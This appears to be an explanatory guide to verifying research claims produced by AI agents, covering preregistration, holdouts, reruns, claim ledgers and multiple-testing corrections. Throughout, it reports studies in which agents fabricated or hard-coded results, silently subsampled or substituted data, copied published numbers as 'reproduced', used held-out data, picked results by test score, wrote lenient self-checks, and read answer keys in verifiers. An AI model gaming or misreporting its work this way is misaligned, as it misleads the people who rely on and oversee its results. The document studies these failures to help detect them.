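The gap in ideas was larger, at 2.23 standard deviations, and Li concludes that ideas account for 71% of the difference in quality. That figure is 2.23 divided by the sum of 2.23 and 0.90, so it holds only if two very different scales are comparable. The models that rated the ideas were also trained mainly on management research, with journal prestige as a proxy for idea quality. A paper's place in the tournament correlated more closely with its execution score (0.40) than with its idea score (0.22), which doesn't fit well with the view that ideas are the main problem.

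The details of execution matter more to someone checking a causal claim. Agents did worst at explaining why an effect occurs, and such explanations often suggest further tests of a claim. Agents also relied heavily on difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that didn't. It was the main design in 74% of the AI papers, compared with 24% of the human ones. The design can mislead if the two groups were already following different trends, and a flaw in how agents apply it could affect hundreds of papers at once.

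The small gap in robustness checks, which test whether a result survives changes to the analysis, was not statistically significant. Li takes this as a sign of real competence, but with only 41 human papers, the data are also compatible with a human advantage of up to about 0.4 standard deviations. A more important problem is that Gemini scored only the checks that appeared in the finished papers. An agent that ran 30 checks and reported only the eight that agreed with its main result could score very well.

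The same limitation applies to the tournament as a whole. A judge that reads only the paper can penalise a weak design or a failed test if the paper mentions it. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) reports that the APE judge has instructions to do this, and to reward credible designs even when they find no effect. These criteria are sensible, but if two papers had the same text, and one described a real effect while the other described the result of hidden confounding, the judge would have to give them the same score.

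Zampa also found signs that tournament scores depend on how much earlier work covers a paper's topic. He measured how many similar papers each APE paper has in a collection of 1.67 million economics abstracts. AI papers scored about 45 rating points higher for each standard deviation of coverage (95% interval 7 to 83). For human papers the estimate was 11 points (−34 to 56). Agents may write better papers when there is more earlier work to imitate, or the judge may prefer familiar work whatever its quality. Zampa leans towards the first explanation because the human papers showed no clear pattern. I would not put much weight on the difference between AI and human papers, because there were only 41 human papers and the interval for them is wide.

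Agreement and consistency don't show that a model's preferred claims are true. Robin used a language model to rank its drug candidates, and Ghareeb and colleagues found that it made the same choice in 88% of repeated comparisons, while human experts did so in 61%. But a judge that always favoured familiar topics would also be consistent. Ranking above published papers wouldn't prove much about a paper's truth either, since only about half of the social science papers in the SCORE programme replicated. Testing whether a model prefers papers that are right would require replicating some from the top and bottom of its ranking and checking whether the top ones hold up more often. Until that is done, a high rank is a reason to read a paper first, but it is little evidence that the policy had the claimed effect.

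### The enzyme finding

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first discovery from its new molecular biology laboratory, where 950 Claude agents had searched DNA sequences for 21 hours. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) explains that the agents had noticed a repeating pattern around a known enzyme, not an entirely new sequence. Anthropic said nobody had described this pattern before, and compared it to the one that led to the gene-editing technology CRISPR. Some biologists objected, and one argued in a widely shared post that finding clusters of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part.

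As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does. The finding is a description of something in the data, so there is no causal claim to test until someone works out the system's function.

According to MIT Technology Review, critics also questioned whether the finding was new, pointing to earlier research, and suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. The dispute matters for checking as well as for credit, because if an agent has seen an earlier result, its agreement with that result is not independent confirmation.

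### How far each claim got

For a claim about human health or behaviour, the kinds of confirmation in these cases can be put in rough order, from weakest to strongest:

| Confirmation | Example | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It fits the literature or pleases a judge | High-ranking APE papers | Almost anything, including the numbers |
| Someone gets the same result from the same data | SOD2 and heart scarring | Chance, confounding, shared assumptions |
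| The pattern appears in new data | Gene activity in ageing neurons | Confounding that both datasets share |
| A controlled experiment in cells or organoids shows the effect | Ripasudil, KIRA6, vorinostat | The effect may not carry over to patients |
| A controlled experiment in people shows the effect | None of the results above | Chance, flaws in the trial, differences between patients |

How the evidence ranks depends on the claim. An experiment on cultured cells is the best evidence available that ripasudil makes those cells engulf more beads, but it is only an early step towards showing that the drug treats blindness. Results in cells may not carry over to patients. Binimetinib, for example, inhibited most of the leukaemia cell lines at very low concentrations but had done little for the patients in the earlier trial.

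The supplement claim is about people, and it hasn't reached even the second row because nobody has rerun the agent's code. Rerunning it would take minutes. A trial large enough to detect a fall in heart disease from 8% to 6% would need thousands of people and probably years. The quicker checks can't replace that trial, but they can show whether it is worth running.

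## Fixing the question, the plan and the held-back data in advance

The first check on an agent's claim is for a person to settle the question, the method and the rule for success before the run, then compare the agent's report with that plan. After the run, reasons for preferring the analysis that worked are easy to find, and an agent can write them fluently.

### What a plan for an agent has to fix

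A good plan fixes the estimand, the sample, the outcome, the variables to adjust for, the statistical test and the result that would count as support. A plan for an agent also needs to limit the number of attempts, because time and money no longer do.

The supplement claim raises a problem of timing. The agent came across the supplement while searching the survey, so nobody could have named it in a plan beforehand. A person can get round this by writing the plan in two stages. Before the search, the person limits the number of analyses and sets aside data that the agent can't open, called a holdout. After the search, the person picks one claim and writes down exactly how to test it, and only then opens the holdout. For the invented supplement study, the plan could look like this:

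| Stage | Item | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Search limit | 60 analyses of the current survey, all logged |
| Before the search | Holdout | The next round of the survey, with 5,600 new adults |
| Before opening the holdout | Estimand | Risk of heart disease if every adult took one standard dose a day for at least a year ÷ risk if nobody took any |
| Before opening the holdout | Sample | Everyone interviewed, with missing answers filled in by one named method |
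| Before opening the holdout | Outcome | A "yes" to the question about a doctor's diagnosis of heart disease |
| Before opening the holdout | Adjustments | Age, sex, smoking, income and exercise, in the questionnaire's own categories |
| Before opening the holdout | Test | One named regression model that gives a risk ratio and a 95% interval |
| Before opening the holdout | Decision rule | The association holds up if the whole interval is below 1, and otherwise it doesn't |
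| Before opening the holdout | Attempts | One |

The entries need to be this specific. "Adjust for lifestyle" would leave the agent dozens of versions to choose from.

A new survey round makes a better holdout than half of the existing round. If the agent searched data from 2,800 adults and the other 2,800 served as the holdout, the final test would miss a real fall in risk from 8% to 6% almost half the time.

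Writing down the estimand can also expose a problem that no analysis will fix, and it is better to find such a problem before the agent runs 60 analyses. If the survey recorded only whether people take the supplement now, it can't show whether they started before or after they got heart disease, so the decision rule in the table refers to an association.

### Whether plans change what researchers report

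Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart disease trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The treatment improved the main outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published later, all of which had registered their main outcome before publication. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on another heart-related measure. Without registration, the researchers could have presented that measure as the main result.

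Registration may not explain the whole fall. Of the 25 later trials, 18 started before the public registry opened in 2000, so they registered after they had begun. The later treatments may also have been less effective.

Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 economics articles on randomized trials. Economists can register a trial without attaching an analysis plan, and registration alone made no visible difference to p-hacking or publication bias. Detailed plans looked more useful, since among results close to the 0.05 threshold, the share that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower for registered trials with a full plan than for those without one. However, trials with a plan didn't differ clearly from unregistered trials, so the gap may partly reflect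 which researchers choose to register and write plans.

*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that had no preregistration. The average share of positive results was nearly the same, at 69% and 68%. The preregistered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 people, compared with 116). This should help them detect more real effects, which could have hidden a drop in false positives, but adjusting for sample size didn't reveal any difference.

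Registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist, are associated with much larger differences, as in the psychology comparison mentioned earlier. *Registered reports*, an analysis of 60 papers on psychic phenomena, found that 28% of the tests in ordinary papers were significant, compared with 8% in registered reports. If psychic powers don't exist, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance, and the 8% is statistically compatible with that. The format can also work for existing data, which most agents use. *Registered reports in forensic science* explains that authors then submit the plan before they look at the data.

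Ordinary preregistration does less partly because many plans are vague. Brodeur and colleagues give the example of a plan that lists "health outcomes" instead of the incidence of cardiac arrest. About a third of the estimates in the preregistered articles were for outcomes the researchers hadn't registered.

Researchers also depart from their plans without telling readers. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 preregistered psychology studies and found that only two followed their plans completely and nine disclosed none of their changes. Reviewers often don't check the plans. *The Uptake of Preregistration* cites a study of 201 preregistered articles in which only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration. Changing a plan can improve a study, but readers need to know about the change to judge how demanding the test was.

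Even a detailed plan is convincing only if it was written before the analysis. Brodeur and colleagues registered a plan for their own study, but they call it exploratory because they can't prove that they hadn't already analysed the data. When an agent finishes an analysis in 15 minutes, the date on a plan is even weaker evidence. Controlling what the agent can open and change is safer than relying on the date.

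### An agent loop with fixed rules

Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, describes a way to do this with an ordinary coding agent and four files:

- an instruction contract, which sets out the goal, the rules and the number of attempts
- an evaluator, a program that runs each analysis on fixed data and returns a score, and which the agent may not edit
- one script that the agent may edit, containing the analysis itself
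- a log of every attempt, including failures

The procedure goes as follows:

1. The evaluator scores a simple starting script.
2. The agent reads the log and edits the script.
3. The evaluator runs the new version on the search data.
4. The agent records the score and a short description in the log.
5. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the new version. Otherwise it goes back to the previous best one.
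6. The agent repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used up its attempts.
7. The researcher scores the final script once on the holdout.

The agent makes the log entry before deciding whether to keep the script, so an interrupted session is less likely to lose a failed attempt. Saving each version also lets someone recompute the scores later.

Shin tested the procedure on forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. Each quarter, 23 professional forecasters give different predictions, and the task is to combine them into one. A simple average is notoriously hard to beat. Three separate runs, all using Claude Opus 4.6, made 661 attempts in total on data up to 2016. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the runs had ended, so there was no holdout file for the agent to find. The table gives the typical size of the forecast errors, with the simple average's error set to 1.

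| Method | Search data | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best earlier method on the search data | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Run 1 (232 attempts) | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Run 2 (228 attempts) | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Run 3 (201 attempts) | 0.81 | 1.09 | 1.17 |

All three runs beat every benchmark on the search data. On the holdout, two still did better than the simple average and one did worse. The gains also shrank sharply. Run 2 cut the error by 49% on the search data but by only 19% on the holdout. Run 3 did better than Run 1 on the search data but worse on the holdout, so someone who saw only the search scores would have ranked them in the wrong order.

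The holdout covers only 36 quarters, and none of the three differences from the simple average was statistically significant. When Shin rebuilt the whole dataset from newer sources, Run 3 was 4% better than the simple average instead of 9% worse. The test therefore gives good evidence that search scores are too optimistic, but weaker evidence about which of the three methods is best.

The runs also show which rules an agent is likely to follow. In the contract, the agent was instructed to find a way to tune one existing method without combining it with others, but was also encouraged to try "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. All three runs eventually went beyond tuning. Run 2 ranked the forecasters by recent accuracy and corrected for their latest error. Software can detect an edit to the wrong file more easily than a working script that departs from the researcher's intention,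 so it helps to put as many rules as possible into the evaluator. For the supplement study, the evaluator could pass the agent only the permitted variables, which is more reliable than asking it to ignore the rest.

Choosing the score is harder for a causal claim, because nobody knows the true effect. If the agent tried to minimise the p-value for the supplement, it would be doing what Shin calls "automated p-hacking". For a similar problem in wage data, Shin suggests scoring how well the control variables predict the outcome and handling the effect of interest separately. Here, the agent would look for the best way to predict heart disease from variables such as age and smoking, and a person would calculate the supplement's risk ratio only after that choice was final. The agent would then have no reason to pick adjustments that favour the supplement.

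This makes the search more trustworthy, but as Shin acknowledges, it doesn't establish causation. The held-back data can have the same confounding as the search data, just as a replication can have the same confounding as the original study.

### Why a holdout wears out

A holdout is a fair test only while the analysis doesn't depend on it. If the supplement claim fails on the next round of the survey, and the agent uses that result to revise the claim and try again, the new claim has been fitted partly to the holdout.

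*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how badly reusing a holdout can mislead. The paper describes a simulation with 20,000 records, each with 10,000 variables of random noise and a random label, split evenly into a search set and a holdout. The simulated analyst kept the variables that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves. About 500 noise variables can be expected to pass this test by luck. Each one that passes agrees with the label slightly too often in the holdout, and these small errors add up. A predictor built from 500 variables appeared to be right more than 63% of the time in both halves, although no predictor could do better than 50% on new data.

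Standard corrections for multiple tests work when someone can list the tests in advance. They don't cover this case, because each new analysis depends on earlier answers from the holdout. Dwork and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout and reveals as little as possible:

1. A person sets a threshold, an amount of random noise and a budget of failures.
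2. The agent asks about an average, such as the accuracy of a predictor.
3. The algorithm calculates this average on the search data and on the holdout.
4. If the two differ by less than the threshold (plus some noise), the algorithm returns the value from the search data. The agent learns only that the two roughly agree.
5. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout value with noise added, and takes one from the budget.
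6. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

Most answers reveal almost nothing about the holdout, and the added noise makes the rest hard to exploit. The idea comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's data. In the noise experiment, the algorithm prevented the false 63% result. In a second experiment, where 20 of the variables were related to the label, it still let the analyst find a good predictor.

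The mathematical guarantee is impressive for very large datasets, since the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout as long as few of them fail. It is of little use for a survey. If an agent asks 60 questions and every answer must be within one percentage point of the truth, with 95% confidence, the main theorem requires a holdout of about 130 million people even with the smallest possible budget.

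Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiments, and these worked well, but their threshold was 0.04, or four percentage points. The supplement claim rests on a gap of two points, so the algorithm could confirm that gap even if the holdout showed no difference. With 5,600 people, it is better to open the holdout once and collect new data for the next claim.

### What the model may already know

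Shin warns that even when an agent can't access the holdout file, its language model may have learned about the held-out data in training. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, after Shin's holdout period had ended, so the model's training data may cover much of that period.

The damage here is probably limited. Each script received only data from before the date it was forecasting, so the model's memory could influence the choice of method but couldn't directly supply the growth figures. The two successful runs also did better relative to the average when 2020 was excluded, so knowing about the pandemic can't fully explain their success.

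A health survey is more vulnerable because researchers may already have published papers on the same supplement using the survey round later set aside as a holdout. An agent that remembers such a paper can propose its finding as a new hypothesis, and the holdout will appear to confirm it even though the hypothesis came from the same data.

The strongest protection against a model repeating findings from its training data is to use data collected after training ended, or data that nobody has published or analysed. A simpler precaution is to have the model predict the result before giving it any data. A confident, accurate prediction is a warning sign that the result was in its training data, but a wrong one doesn't rule this out, because a different question might still elicit the result.

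### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Another problem arises when a language model produces part of the data. Suppose the survey includes written food diaries, and the agent uses a model to judge who eats healthily so that it can adjust for diet. Small changes to the prompt can change those judgments and therefore the supplement's estimated effect. Someone could try 50 prompts, then preregister the one that gives the result they want as if it were the first they had tried. Preregistration normally works because the data don't exist yet, but anyone can run a released model at any time.

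*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers commit in advance to running their analysis on a model that has not yet been released. They develop the procedure on current models, then register the prompts, settings and analysis, along with rules for which future models qualify. They run the real analysis on the first qualifying model released after registration. The rules have to be clear enough for an outsider to decide whether a new model qualifies.

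To test this, Thomas and colleagues used two questions with known answers. In one, models estimated how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, where the true number was presumably zero. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, which should be the second day about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a result as hacked if it was at least three percentage points above the truth. They then checked whether the same combination also gave a false result on the next model.

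| Test | Hacked results | Failed to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Preregistered test, both questions | 7 | 6 (86%) |

For the last row, they followed their own advice by registering the experiment in March 2026 and running it on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model to appear. The median wait for someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have been about ten days. In simulations with real differences in calories, moving to the next model detected them about as often as measuring again with the same model.

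These results are less impressive than they look because the three-point bar is low. With 100 food diaries, the second day would have to win at least 59% of the time to pass a conventional significance test, and only two results in the whole diary experiment were that high. Most of the "hacks" that disappeared were therefore shifts too small to support a significant finding. Larger distortions might carry over more often.

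The protocol also can't make a model accurate. On the food diaries, Grok 4.20 gave false results with two combinations that had looked harmless on the previous model. Someone who had registered either one in good faith would have reported an effect that wasn't there. Researchers still need to compare some of the model's judgments with known answers to catch such errors.

Waiting for a new model doesn't help with ordinary calculations, because a newer agent running the same supplement analysis on the same survey will get the same 0.75. It can also worsen the memory problem, since a newer model has usually been trained on more recent text, including papers about the holdout. A study that relies on both safeguards therefore needs a holdout that is still unpublished when the new model's training ends.

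## Tracing reported results to the data and code

A plan and a holdout protect a claim only if the numbers in the agent's report come from the planned analysis of the real data. To check this, a person needs the original data, the code, the trace and the report, and works through four steps:

1. Confirm where the data came from and count the rows.
2. Rerun the code in a clean environment.
3. Match every number in the report to an output.
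4. Compare the methods in the report with the methods in the code.

The data come first because a rerun on the wrong file can reproduce every number perfectly.

### How often reports and records disagree

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. Most of the problems came from scientists at US national laboratories, who proposed follow-ups to their own papers. For each problem, each agent had to submit a paper with its code and logs, and every number in the paper had to match a log entry. An AI judge compared the papers with the records and found integrity problems in 114 of the 135 papers.

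| Problem | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| Paper and code don't match | 90 |
| Numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 |
| Held-out data used during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

A paper failed if it broke even one rule, and some breaches were small, such as reporting ten repeats of an experiment when the logs contained nine. But a looser standard wouldn't have let many more papers pass, since 104 would still have failed if meeting 90% of the criteria had been enough.

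The choice of judge makes more difference. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra graded the papers, including 15 it had written itself, 11 of which passed. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both judges rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest, so favouritism probably doesn't explain that ranking. But the overall failure rate of 84% could be quite different with another judge.

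### Check the data first

The person checking the result downloads the dataset again from its publisher and compares it with the file the agent used. A quick way to do this is to compare the files' checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character almost always changes the code. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) publishes checksums for its agents' external data, along with instructions for retrieving the files.

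Next, the person checking the claim counts the rows in the raw file, after each exclusion or merge, and in the data used to fit the final model. Each drop in the count needs a reason, and a rise after a merge often means that some people now appear twice.

A small unexplained drop in sample size can change a finding. Suppose the publisher of the invented health survey lists 6,000 adults, but the agent analysed only 5,600. The missing 400 are 200 supplement users, of whom 40 have heart disease, and 200 non-users, of whom 16 do. Putting them back moves the risk ratio from 0.75 to 0.87, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.04, and raises the p-value from 0.0035 to about 0.12, so the finding depended on dropping 7% of the sample.

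Agents sometimes change the data without telling the reader. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine learning research and write papers about it. The systems had to develop a method for identifying which strings of coloured shapes satisfy a hidden rule, a task the researchers invented so that it couldn't have appeared in their training data.

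One experiment looked for data leakage, which here means using the test data to build the method. The researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a method built without the test data could score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest leakage.

They found no peeking in 20 runs of each system. In four runs, however, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%, and its code had cut down the supplied data or generated new data. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs and didn't mention it in either paper. In one of these, it made up a dataset to speed up the work and got a score below the ceiling. Checking only suspicious results can therefore miss altered data, so someone has to look at what the code loaded.

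| Problem | What it can look like in a trace |
|---|---|
| Fabricated results | A reported number with no output behind it, or a result typed into the code as a constant |
| Substituted data | A file fails to load, and the next version of the code generates random values or opens a different file |
| Silent subsampling | A command keeps the first 1,000 rows for a quick test, and nobody removes it before the final run |

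The review standard in *FARS* (2026), which covers a system that generated 166 papers, puts results that contradict the logs in the same category as results that reviewers can't trace to any file. The two are worth separating because a contradiction shows that the report is wrong, whereas a missing file may only mean that the agent calculated something and didn't save it.

### Rerun the code in a clean environment

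A clean environment is a fresh computer or virtual machine that contains only the raw data, the code and the software needed to run it. On the agent's own machine, a script may read a file left over from an earlier version of the analysis. The report then contains numbers that the current code can't produce, and a rerun on the same machine won't reveal the problem.

Agents can do much of this work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. In each task, an agent must reproduce a particular result, such as a coefficient, from the original data and code. Apart from ten impossible tasks where data or code were missing, the researchers kept only results that came out identically in three manual runs. The scores therefore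 measure the agents' skill and can't show how much of the literature is reproducible.

They tested Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex. Both companies have since released stronger models.

| Measure | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks with no answer | 0% | 17.8% |
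| Impossible tasks recognised, without the paper | 100% | 100% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, with the paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, with the paper and a prompt to match it | 70.0% | 60.0% |

Codex often failed for mundane reasons, such as missing software packages, incompatible versions and file paths that existed only on the original researcher's computer. These failures are at least visible, but Codex also gave wrong answers to about a quarter of the tasks it completed. Someone could easily mistake such an answer for evidence against the original paper, so a rerun that disagrees with a report needs checking too.

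The last three rows of the table matter most for checking. Without the paper, both agents recognised every impossible task. With it, they sometimes copied the published number and presented it as a reproduced result. Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the agents to look for defensible approaches that came closest to the published findings, and they emphasise that Claude Code's score then fell from 100% to 70%. But Claude Code scored 63% with the paper and no such prompt, so access to the paper seems to explain the fall. The prompt may have hurt Codex, whose score fell from 90% to 60%. These comparisons are rough because there were only ten impossible tasks, each run three times.

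Even a paper's title may reveal too much to an agent rerunning its analysis. Alizadeh and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex on 28 social science papers from an older benchmark. Both agents got every answer right when they could see titles and authors, but without this information Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. A person or another agent who reruns an agent's analysis should therefore work without the report and write down the results before comparing them with it.

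### Match every number to its output

Some errors are visible in the report alone. In the supplement study, 168 out of 2,800 should be 6%, and 6% divided by 8% should be 0.75. Simple checks like these catch many errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research in which a program called statcheck recalculated about 250,000 p-values in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers.

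A reported number can match one in the agent's files and still come from the wrong analysis. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced a sample of numbers from 18 *Into the Unknown* papers by hand. Of the 53 results that lacked proper support, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but for a different experiment, measure or run. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that this is true of about four in five unsupported numbers. In one paper, an agent reported a standard deviation as an average error. In another, the agent reported that a method multiplied the number of operations by 1.57, but the matching 1.57 in its files was a time in seconds.

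Searching the files for each number is therefore a poor test. In this sample, it would have accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The trace of the supplement study contains 60 analyses, so 0.75 could easily appear several times, perhaps once as the risk ratio for all adults and once for men over 60. The person needs to find the output with both the right label and the right value.

A claim ledger makes this easier by listing the source of every number in the report. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) has one that links each numerical claim to a file and line. For the invented study, it might begin like this:

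| Number in the report | Output file | Label in the file | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 cases | run_37.csv | Heart disease, users, all adults | model_37.py |
| 224 cases | run_37.csv | Heart disease, non-users, all adults | model_37.py |
| Risk ratio 0.75 | run_37.csv | Users compared with non-users, unadjusted | model_37.py |

An ordinary program can then do much of the matching. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), code recalculates the numbers in a paper and rejects any comparison that an agent calls significant but whose p-value is above 0.05. Language models handle only questions that require reading, such as whether a claim goes beyond its evidence.

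Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that works without a ledger. It looks for a matching value, compares the words around the number in the paper with the label in the file, and checks that slightly different values wouldn't fit equally well. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 matches it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of the results, and most of the rest were traceable too. So a failed match is a reason to check by hand, not evidence of fabrication. The researchers also tried a language model, which found far more of the genuine matches but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the program accepted seven.

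Ledgers can work on a very large scale. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a twelve-week study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, in which 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly on small language models. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files, or about 2,000 numbers per study, far too many for a person to trace by hand. Other agents recalculated some of the headline findings from the saved outputs and reproduced every claim they tested.

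This is a much better record than the one in *Into the Unknown*, but the two aren't directly comparable. The audits started from saved output files, so they could confirm that a number followed from its file, but not how the values in the file were produced.

### Compare the stated methods with the code

In the same study, the agents had founded a journal, and its referees stopped work when their credit ran out. The agent editor then read the code of three waiting submissions and found within 15 minutes that the code did not match the claims in any of them. In one submission, a script had overwritten failed attempts with the correct answer. In another, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In the third, the prompt contained the functions that the model was supposed to discover.

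A ledger wouldn't have caught the overwritten attempts, because the output file would contain the reported number and a rerun would reproduce it. Someone has to read the code to check what the number measures.

A good way to check a reported result is to write a short description of the method from the code alone, covering the sample, outcome, adjustments, model and any step that changes the results. The person checking then compares it with the report and the plan. For example, if the agent reports that it adjusted the supplement result for smoking, the final model should include smoking, and the code shouldn't have dropped it because of missing answers.

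An agent's work has to be checked against the plan written before the run, because the agent's own checklist may repeat its mistakes. In an example from Lee and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method under two settings but scheduled them under only one. It then wrote a program to check that the work was complete, using its own schedule as the list of required runs. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs had finished, although four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues found this sort of lenient self-checking in 58 of the 64 submissions whose records they read.

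As in Shin's loop, the agent shouldn't be able to edit the code that checks its work. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a system that blocks its agents from the files containing the checks.

The other three experiments by Luo and colleagues looked at choices that a finished paper may present as routine:

- **Choice of datasets.** The systems had to pick four of 20 datasets, which had random names and ranged from easy to hard. In runs where it made a choice, Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list 82% of the time, whatever their difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly until the researchers showed it the best previous score for each dataset. It then picked from the easiest of five levels 47% of the time, up from 18%.
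- **Choice of measure.** The researchers defined two equally good measures of accuracy and arranged the errors in the test data so that one would look better. Neither system consistently favoured the flattering one. But Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions mentioned first, and The AI Scientist v2 ignored both in 16 of 40 runs and used something else.
- **Choice of result.** Each system had to pick the best of five candidate studies. The researchers then reversed the candidates' test scores and left their training and validation scores alone. The AI Scientist v2 had never picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores, but it did so 49% of the time once that candidate had the best test score. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

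The third experiment found a bias towards good test results, which is a form of the selective choice that p-hacking checks address. The first two found something less worrying, but a reader would still want to know that an agent chose its datasets because they were at the top of a list.

Agents can do better than this. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues) describes a research agent from Google. The developers reran the code for the agent's papers and compared it line by line with the written methods. They report that the scores reproduced and the methods matched. But they did this audit themselves, and the papers were about beating existing scores in AI research. Rerunning the code settles much more of the question for that kind of result than for a causal claim.

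### How much the logs and code reveal

Luo and colleagues also measured how much harder these flaws are to find without the trace. For each of the four flaws (leakage and the three kinds of choice), they assembled 200 research projects, half of which had the flaw. A language model looking for the flaw was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a later version of the research in which the figures are 54% and 82%.

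The improvement was largest for data leakage, where accuracy rose from 46% to 80%. Neither system had leaked data on its own, so the researchers planted this flaw by editing the code and the logs. Planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones. Because logs can be edited this way, a log is good evidence only if nobody could change it after the run. The computer that runs the agent should therefore save the log somewhere the agent can't write to.

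Even with the full record, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given flaw, fewer than a quarter of the model's warnings would be correct. A person would still have to open the file behind each warning and decide whether the flaw is real.

### When every number checks out

The agents in the 936-agent study recorded their numbers well but interpreted them much less reliably. According to Maier, 68% of the 552 abstracts with null results treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. At one point, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and described the pattern as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. The errors had occurred, so tracing the plot back to the logs would have confirmed the plotted data.

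The supplement claim could also pass all four steps. The survey file could be genuine and complete, and rerunning the code could give 0.75 again, even if exercise explains the whole difference. The agent's other 59 analyses could be just as easy to reproduce, and reproducing the reported one exactly doesn't show why the agent chose it.

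## Detecting p-hacking and correcting for the number of tests

A p-value of 0.0035 is much weaker evidence if the supplement agent ran all 60 analyses and reported the one with the smallest p-value than if it ran a single analysis chosen in advance.

### How 60 tests produce a finding

Suppose that nothing the agent tested has any relationship with heart disease, and that the 60 tests are independent, meaning that the result of one says nothing about the others. Then:

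- expected number of p-values below 0.05 = 60 × 0.05 = 3
- chance of at least one below 0.05 = 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%
- chance of at least one at or below 0.0035 = 1 − 0.9965⁶⁰ ≈ 19%

An agent that searches this way will nearly always find a statistically significant result, even when no real effect exists. About one time in five, it will find one as impressive as the supplement result.

### Two ways to correct for it

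The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. For the supplement, 60 × 0.0035 is 0.21, well above 0.05. Equivalently, a p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 60, or about 0.00083, to count as significant. The correction keeps the chance of any false finding among the 60 tests at 5% or less.

However, the correction misses many real effects. If the supplement really cut the risk from 8% to 6%, a survey of this size would give a p-value below 0.00083 only about 34% of the time, compared with 83% for the usual threshold of 0.05. The corrected p-value of 0.21 is therefore weak evidence that the supplement works, but it doesn't show that the supplement is useless.

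The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all the findings declared. To keep that share at 5%, a person sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a limit of its rank × 0.05 ÷ 60. The person then finds the last p-value on the list that is within its limit, and declares that result and everything above it significant. Here are the five smallest p-values from two invented versions of the agent's log, in which the other 55 are all above 0.1:

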